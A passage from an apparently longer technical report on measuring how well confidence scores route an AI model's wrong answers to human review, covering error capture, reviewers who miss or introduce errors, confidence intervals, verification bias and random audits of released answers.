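| Gemma 2 9B | all | 32% | 38% | 39% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 9B | confident | 22% | 22% | 34% | 33% |

Random review would catch 20% of the errors in every row. Scores based on the models' outputs caught 7% to 25% of confident errors, and the probes caught 26% to 40%. For Llama, the output scores caught fewer confident errors than random review would, because most reviews went to answers the model was visibly unsure about.

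Total capture does not show some of these differences. For Llama, the combined score and the probe both caught 38% of all errors, but the probe caught more than twice as many confident ones. The early probe caught the fewest errors overall but the largest number of confident errors.

How much this matters depends on the model, since confident errors made up about 62% of Qwen's errors but only 13% of Llama's. Wang also tested a policy that uses part of the review budget on the answers with the lowest combined scores and the rest on those the probe ranks as most doubtful. For Llama, this policy raised the share of all errors caught from 38% to 40% but lowered the share of confident errors caught from 26% to 16%, so a team worried about confident errors would have done better with the probe alone.

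The probe's biggest advantage was on errors that a financial firm might well consider serious. Some confident answers gave the right figure with the wrong sign, such as reporting a fall as a rise. The probe separated these errors from confident correct answers with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.61 for the combined score. Its advantage was almost as large for wrong calculations. These results come from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answering numerical questions. A probe trained on one of Wang's two benchmarks did much worse on the other.

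AURC gives extra weight to errors with high confidence, but it ranks each error by the score being tested. If one score places a wrong answer at the 99th percentile of confidence and another places it at the 50th, the error's weight is 4.6 under the first score and 0.69 under the second, although it would do the same harm. Wang's results support AURC less than they might seem to, because Wang used agreement between repeated answers to define one set of confident errors for each model, then counted how many of them each score caught.

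There is also no reason for harm to follow AURC's weights. An error at the 99th percentile of confidence counts exactly twice as much as one at the 90th, regardless of what the errors are about. In the running example, swapping a serious error with an ordinary one at another position leaves AURC unchanged, even if the swap moves the serious error out of the review queue. The weighting would make more sense if users saw the confidence scores and trusted high ones more, since a confident error would then be more likely to mislead them. Even then, weighting those errors by their measured harm would be better.

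### Reviewed errors that stay wrong

Error capture includes errors that reviewers see but don't correct. Park and colleagues therefore also report the share of wrong answers that remain wrong after review:

share left unrepaired = 1 − (reviewed errors that reviewers can repair) / W.

The table gives the results for their two queues. The risk queue uses only the risk of error, and the combined queue also uses ease of repair and severity.

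| Measure, lower is better | Risk queue | Combined queue | Lowest possible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers left unreviewed | 0.605 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Wrong answers left unrepaired | 0.881 | 0.716 | 0.600 |
| Unreviewed share weighted by severity | 0.549 | 0.668 | 0.43 |

The queues nearly tie in the first row because there were only 144 reviews for 360 errors, which limited how many errors any queue could capture. When only 20% of the answers were wrong, the risk queue left 28% of the errors unreviewed and the combined queue left 21%.

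In the main test, the combined queue repaired more errors, but harm-weighted capture (1 minus the last row) fell from 45% to 33%. Results by error type from one run of the test show why capture fell.

| Type of error | Severity | Ease of repair | Reviewed by combined queue | Repairable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong number | 1 | 1.00 | 56 of 60 | 60 |
| Reversed direction | 1 | 0.81 | 30 of 60 | 60 |
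| Unsupported addition | 2 | 0.42 | 13 of 60 | 32 |
| Conclusion that doesn't follow | 3 | 0.20 | 45 of 120 | 0 |
| Overstated scope | 2 | 0.09 | 0 of 60 | 0 |

The combined queue sent reviewers nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the overstated claims, which have twice the severity. Park and colleagues also used the true labels to build a queue sorted by severity alone, with the most severe errors first. That queue instead led to only about 8 repairs out of 360 errors, because most of the reviews went to conclusions that the study's rules treat as impossible to repair.

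Park and colleagues assigned severity and ease of repair themselves, by type of error, so the conflict between the two comes largely from their assumptions. The results are also sensitive to the values they chose. When they raised both components of the ease-of-repair estimate by 0.2, the combined queue left slightly more errors unrepaired than the risk queue (0.888 compared with 0.881).

Their measure also doesn't credit reviewers for withholding an answer or passing it to a specialist. Yet a reviewer who sees that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence can prevent harm this way without knowing the right conclusion. The share left unrepaired is therefore most useful when reviewers have to send a corrected answer, while harm-weighted capture may be a better guide when they can hold answers back.

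Reviewers may also miss errors in the work they check. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, doctors checked AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

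Reviewers can do much better on other tasks. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from it removed the mistake, and the least experienced left it in.

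These differences matter because reviewers may be worse at correcting serious errors than ordinary ones. If they correct 90% of the ordinary errors they see and 50% of the serious ones, then in 100 reviews allocated by score B they will correct about 51 of the 90 ordinary errors (57%) but only 1.5 of the 10 serious ones (15%). A test of the review process should therefore record corrections of serious errors separately.

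### Reviewers who introduce errors

Reviewers can also change correct answers to wrong ones. If they correct a share a of the errors they see and spoil a share d of the correct answers, M reviews with precision π reduce the number of errors by

M × (π × a − (1 − π) × d).

Suppose reviewers correct 80% of the errors they review and make 10% of the correct answers wrong. With 100 reviews, score B leads to 48 corrections and 4 new errors, a net gain of 44 correct answers. Score C leads to a net gain of 17. Score A, which amounts to random review, leads to 8 corrections and 9 new errors, a net loss of 1. Review precision therefore affects the quality of the final answers as well as the reviewers' workload.

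Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, measured both effects using models as reviewers. Their main classifier labelled news articles as negative, neutral or positive towards a named person or organisation. Another model then reconsidered the 10% of predictions in which the classifier was least confident.

Corrective value, meaning whether a particular reviewer improves the predictions they receive, is distinct from calibration and error ranking. A system can be well calibrated and rank its errors well but still gain nothing from review.

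On SentiCoref, a collection of Slovenian news, the queue contained 216 predictions. Of these, 90 (42%) were wrong, about twice the error rate of the whole collection. The table shows how different reviewers changed the results. Macro-F1 measures accuracy, giving the three labels equal weight however common they are. The F1 for one label combines the share of the classifier's predictions of that label that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

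| Reviewer | Errors corrected | New errors | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second classifier replaces the first | 24 | 59 | −3.30 |
| Average of the two classifiers | 20 | 42 | −2.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B, name hidden | 8 | 17 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B, name shown | 11 | 9 | +0.90 |
| Perfect reviewer | 90 | 0 | +9.14 |

The best real reviewer achieved about a tenth of the possible gain, and the 95% interval for its gain, from −0.28 to +2.31, includes zero. The second classifier corrected more errors than Gemma but spoiled far more correct predictions. Averaging the two classifiers corrected 22% of the errors in the queue and spoiled 33% of the correct predictions. By the formula above, averaging could have helped only if more than 60% of the queue had been wrong.

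The same approach worked better on NewsMTSC, a collection of English political news. Averaging two classifiers corrected 25 errors and introduced 12, while Gemma with the name shown corrected 16 and introduced 5. Both raised macro-F1 by more than a point, out of a possible 5.05. The queues had similar error rates (45% and 42%), so the difference came mainly from how the reviewers handled them. People may correct and introduce errors at very different rates from these models, but a team can count their corrections and new errors in the same way.

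In the SentiCoref table, Gemma with the name hidden introduced nine more errors than it corrected, yet macro-F1 rose slightly. All eight corrections were to articles with a negative or positive label, which are rare in this collection, while 16 of the 17 new errors were on the more common neutral articles. Macro-F1 gives more weight to each error on a rare label. This has the effect of counting those errors as more serious, although the weights are based on label frequency rather than harm. If mislabelling a neutral article as hostile could damage someone's reputation, errors on neutral articles might need more weight instead.

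## How precisely can error capture be estimated, before and after deployment?

The precision of a capture estimate depends mainly on how many errors of the kind being measured are in the test set, not on the set's total size. If a score sends 12 of 20 serious errors to review, capture is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. The interval is almost the same whether the 20 errors came from 1,000 answers or 100,000, because correct answers only help determine the cutoff. With 120 of 200 serious errors sent to review, the interval narrows to 53% to 67%.

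These are Wilson intervals, which work reasonably well for small counts. If p is the measured capture, n the number of errors and z = 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

In the running example, score B caught 3 of the 10 serious errors, so its true capture rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. About 1% of the answers were seriously wrong, so a test set with 200 serious errors would need about 20,000 labelled answers.

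Lawyers face the same estimation problem when they search large collections for documents relevant to a case. Their equivalent of error capture is recall, the share of relevant documents that the search finds. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) calculates how many of the relevant documents in a random sample a search must find to give 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%.

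| Relevant documents in sample | Number the search must find | Share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

By the same calculation, a team with 13 serious errors in its test set can't show 80% capture at this confidence level, even if its score catches all 13.

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes people in the legal field for describing samples by a margin of error that doesn't apply to recall. A popular sample size was 2,399 documents. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), that is enough to estimate, to within 2 percentage points, what share of the unreviewed documents are relevant. But if 1% of a system's answers are seriously wrong, a sample of 2,399 answers contains only about 24 serious errors, and the margin of error for the share of serious errors captured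 is about 20 percentage points.

### One budget or the whole ranking

Error capture at the planned review budget is what a review team wants to know, but AUROC and average capture over all budgets vary less from sample to sample, so they can often detect a difference between two confidence scores with fewer labels.

Suppose a score misses a share (1 − b)^k of errors at review budget b. At a 10% budget, a score with k = 8.7 catches 60% of errors and one with k = 6.6 catches 50%. If an evaluator tests each score on a separate set of 20 errors, this 10-point difference has a standard error of about 16 points. When capture is averaged over all budgets, the difference is only 2.9 points, but its standard error is 3.3 points. Detecting which score is better would therefore take about half as many errors with average capture as with capture at the 10% budget.

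This works because the first score is better at every budget. The curves for scores B and C cross, so more labels would only make an evaluator who relies on AUROC more certain of the wrong choice for 100 reviews. Averaging capture over a narrow range, such as 80 to 120 reviews, is a reasonable compromise because it reduces the effect of a few errors near the cutoff without including budgets the team will never have.

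AURC gains less from using the whole ranking because its largest weights are the hardest to estimate. Zhou and colleagues found that the estimated weights tend to be too low for the most confident outputs and too high for less confident ones.

### Comparing two scores on the same answers

Suppose an old score catches 8 of 20 serious errors and a new one catches 12. The separate intervals for their capture rates, 22% to 61% and 39% to 78%, overlap. But because both scores ranked the same answers, only the errors that one caught and the other missed help to decide which is better.

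A paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the difference in error capture between two confidence scores. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the test answers, with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. Each answer keeps both of its confidence scores. The evaluator calculates capture for each score, records the difference, and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval.

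If the new score catches the same 8 of 20 errors as the old one plus 4 more, the interval for its 20-point gain is roughly 5 to 40 points. This interval understates the uncertainty, because the gain rests on only four errors and resampling can't produce an error that only the old score catches when the test set contains none. The exact McNemar test is a useful check. It counts only the errors on which the scores disagree. If the scores were equally good, the chance that the same score would catch all four is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%.

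*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, September 2026) used both methods in a study of police reports on Texas road crashes. The study had 2,416 usable human judgments about 400 written accounts, with up to 16 per account. Judgments about the same account aren't independent, so the bootstrap resampled whole accounts. A review team should likewise resample by document, customer or conversation when several outputs share a source. If 20 serious errors come from four contracts, and a score tends to catch or miss all the errors in a contract together, the test is closer to one with 4 errors than one with 20.

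### Choosing and testing on the same labels

A capture estimate tends to be too high when an evaluator uses the same labels to choose a score and to measure it. Suppose ten scores each have a true capture of 60%, and an evaluator tests them on 20 errors. If their results varied independently, the best would appear to catch about 77%. Scores for the same answers usually partly agree, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it. Choosing the score on one set of labels and measuring it on another avoids this problem.

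Rafe and Das did this for confidence thresholds. They used Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers, to decide whether each account mentioned things like alcohol or phone use. They then calculated what share of the records it flagged people would have to read for 90% of the rest to be correct. The 90% target is for precision, not error capture, but choosing a threshold can make either look better than it is.

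The threshold was chosen on half of the accounts and the result was measured on the other half. The halves were then swapped, and the procedure was repeated over 100 splits. The required review was 0.8% of flagged records on the separate labels, compared with 0.0% on the labels used to choose the threshold. On the separate labels, 90.6% of the accepted records were correct, but the lower confidence bound was 84.4%, so the true figure could be below the target.

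The results for individual questions were less consistent.

| Question | Review needed, same labels | Review needed, separate labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alcohol | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Medical episode | 18.9% | 14.4% |
| Wrong-way driving | 70.9% | 72.2% |
| No seat belt | 71.0% | 63.6% |

Two of the four needed less review on the separate labels, probably because of noise. The seat-belt question had only five positive labels. Ambiguous cases mattered more than the choice of threshold. Rafe and Das left out 49 judgments because the human coders disagreed or were unsure. Counting all 49 as model errors would raise the overall share needing review to 6.9%.

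Repeatedly checking an estimate and stopping when it looks good enough creates the same kind of optimism. Suppose a legal team has a random sample of 10 relevant documents and stops its search once it has found 5 of them. Estimated recall is 50%, but expected recall is about 45% under a formula by Lewis and colleagues. They propose deciding in advance how many sampled documents the search must find, with an allowance for chance. For a target of 80% recall and a sample of 50 relevant documents, the search must find 45 of those documents instead of 40.

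### What the review queue can't show

After deployment, people usually label only the answers they review, so they can't calculate error capture from those labels alone. If reviewers check 100 answers and find 60 errors, review precision is 60%, but capture could be 60% if 40 errors went out unreviewed or 95% if only 3 did.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors often perform a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly on patients whose screening result was abnormal. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that studies overestimate sensitivity when they leave out patients who didn't have the definitive test. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom screening detects, is the medical equivalent of error capture.

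*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Scans were abnormal for 100 patients, and biopsies of 75 of them found 50 cancers. Scans were normal for the other 400, and biopsies of 40 of them found 5 cancers. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling up the count in each group to include the patients without a biopsy gives about 67 detected cancers and 50 missed ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%.

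The correction is very sensitive to the number of missed cancers found. If 2 had been found instead of 5, the estimated sensitivity would be 77%. With 1 it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Screening programmes try to miss few cancers, so they often have little data for estimating how many they miss. A good review queue likewise misses few errors, which makes its error capture hard to estimate.

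The correction also assumes that, among patients with the same screening result, the decision to do a biopsy did not depend on whether they had cancer. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a prostate study in which 221 men were negative on all three screening tests. Only one had a biopsy, and he can't represent the other 220 because he was chosen after software spotted a suspicious area on his scan. The paper repeats the standard recommendation to test a random sample of the people with negative results. User complaints about released answers have a similar weakness, because people complain only about the errors they notice.

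### Auditing released answers

A team can estimate how many errors it missed by auditing a random sample of released answers. Suppose it releases 900 answers, checks 100 of them at random and finds no errors. If 3% of the released answers were wrong, the chance of finding none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The audit is therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%, or about 27 missed errors. If the review queue caught 60 errors, error capture could be as low as 60/87, or 69%.

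With score B, 40 of the 900 released answers are wrong, so an audit of 100 released answers would find about 4 errors. Each audited answer represents nine released ones, so finding 4 errors would lead us to estimate 36 missed errors and a capture of 60/96, or about 63%. The 95% interval for the number of missed errors is about 10 to 89, so the interval for capture is about 40% to 86%.

Answers don't all need the same chance of being audited, as long as the team knows each chance and none is zero. If p_i is the chance of selecting answer i, the estimates are

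missed errors = Σ 1/p_i over audited errors

capture = K / (K + missed errors),

where K is the number of errors found in the queue. Suppose the team audits 60 of 300 released answers about medicine doses and 40 of the 600 others, and finds 3 errors in the first group and 1 in the second. The estimate is 3 × 5 + 1 × 15 = 30 missed errors, for a capture of 67%. One more error in the second group would reduce capture to 57%, so very low selection chances make the result unstable. To estimate the capture of serious errors, the team counts only those, both in K and in the audit.

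Lawyers use a similar check based on elusion, the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. In an "accept on zero" test, they end the search if a random sample of unreviewed documents contains no relevant ones. Lewis and colleagues warn against repeating the test until it passes. With 100 documents per sample and an elusion of 3%, a single test passes about 5% of the time, but at least one of five tests passes about 22% of the time, even if the search hasn't improved.

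Low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall either. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes a search that retrieves 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and leaves 100,000 unretrieved, 3,000 of them relevant. Elusion is only 3%, but the search has missed three quarters of the relevant documents. If an evaluator samples 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, the recall estimate averages 31% instead of the true 25%, because samples with few missed documents raise the average more than samples with many lower it. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own searches an incentive to use small samples, which are less likely to turn up a missed document.

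The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when an audit finds nothing, because it gives a recall of exactly 100% with no uncertainty. For one entry in a 2009 search competition, it gave an upper limit of 107%. Webber recommends simulating many plausible numbers of relevant documents in each part, given what the samples contained, calculating recall each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This was the most accurate of the nine methods he compared in simulations.

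Auditors' mistakes matter more when errors are rare. If auditors wrongly mark 1% of correct answers as errors, the estimate for 900 released answers includes about 9 errors that don't exist. If they overlook a third of the real errors, the estimate of missed errors is a third too low.

### Dividing reviews between the queue and the audit

Every audit review takes time away from the queue. With score B, reviewers find an error in 60% of queue reviews and about 5% of audit reviews. Moving 20 of 100 reviews from the queue to the audit would therefore leave about 11 more errors uncorrected. An audit of 20 is also too small to be informative, because even if it found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

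A team can instead spread the audit over many batches. Auditing 5 answers from each batch of 1,000 means about 3 fewer corrections per batch and gives 100 audited answers after 20 batches. But the combined estimate describes the whole period, so it can hide a recent change.

Webber found that when evaluators have to sample both retrieved and unretrieved documents, putting 80% of the labels into the unretrieved part gives close to the narrowest interval for recall. In a review queue, people already label everything they check, so any extra labels for measuring capture should go to answers released without review.

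The US Internal Revenue Service faces the same conflict. It audits tax returns that are likely to be wrong, and also audits about 15,000 random returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used past random audits to test whether one set of audits could do both jobs. Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment worked well for collecting money, but a model trained on those audits gave badly biased estimates of total unpaid tax. Adding even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias.

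One method for choosing tax returns to audit groups them by predicted underpayment and selects more from the higher groups, while keeping the chance of selection known for every return. Weighting each audited return by the inverse of its chance of selection gives an unbiased estimate of total underpayment. The method collected about as much money as the alternatives, but its estimate is less precise. A review team could use the same design for released answers, auditing a higher share where it expects more errors or greater harm.

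### When the inputs change

A capture estimate from before deployment applies only to similar inputs, and trained probes can rank errors much worse on new types of question. This change may not be visible in the review queue. If a new kind of question causes 50 more errors among the 900 answers released with score B, all with high confidence, reviewers still find 60 errors in 100 reviews, but capture falls from 60% to 40%. Forecasts based on previously calibrated scores would not reflect the change either, but an audit of 100 released answers would find about 10 errors instead of 4.

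*PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, October 2026) used reviewers' labels to decide whether to change the review queue. The study tested systems that detect attacks on computer networks, including types of attack missing from the training data. A detector can confidently label these unfamiliar attacks as harmless, so a queue based on uncertainty misses them. PairAudit looks for predictions that form unusual patterns with those of connected devices or events, and proposes replacing up to a third of the queue with these predictions.

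Before making the full change, the system pairs each proposed case with one it would replace, and reviewers check a random selection of pairs. The system adopts the rest of the change if the estimated probability that it will correct more errors is at least 95% and at least three pairs have favoured one side or the other. It rejects the change if the probability falls below 5%. These reviews count towards a fixed budget of 10% of cases.

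The table shows the average number of errors corrected. Trust Score is an existing method that ranks cases by their distance from known examples and uses no audit. The last row is a control from a field other than security, in which the proposed change was harmful.

| Data | Uncertainty queue | PairAudit | Trust Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UNSW | 225 | 328 | 201 |
| CICIDS | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 |
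| X-IIoTID | 440 | 781 | 399 |
| TON | 383 | 463 | 550 |
| Physics control | 1,120 | 1,097 | 916 |

PairAudit beat the uncertainty queue on all four security datasets and used 5% to 7% of the budget to make its decisions. In the control, it rejected the change after 66 labels and lost 23 corrections, compared with the 257 that would have been lost by making the change without an audit.

The evidence that the audit can tell good changes from bad ones is weaker than the gains suggest. PairAudit adopted the change in every run on the four security datasets, so most of the evidence that it can reject harmful changes comes from the control. Trust Score also corrected more errors on two of the four datasets. Tao and Jiang chose the tasks retrospectively and took the labels from existing datasets, so the study doesn't include reviewers' mistakes.

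A team can't estimate capture from pair audits either. The pairs include only cases that PairAudit proposes to add or remove, so errors in other released answers have no chance of being selected. The team would still need to audit a random sample of everything it releases.
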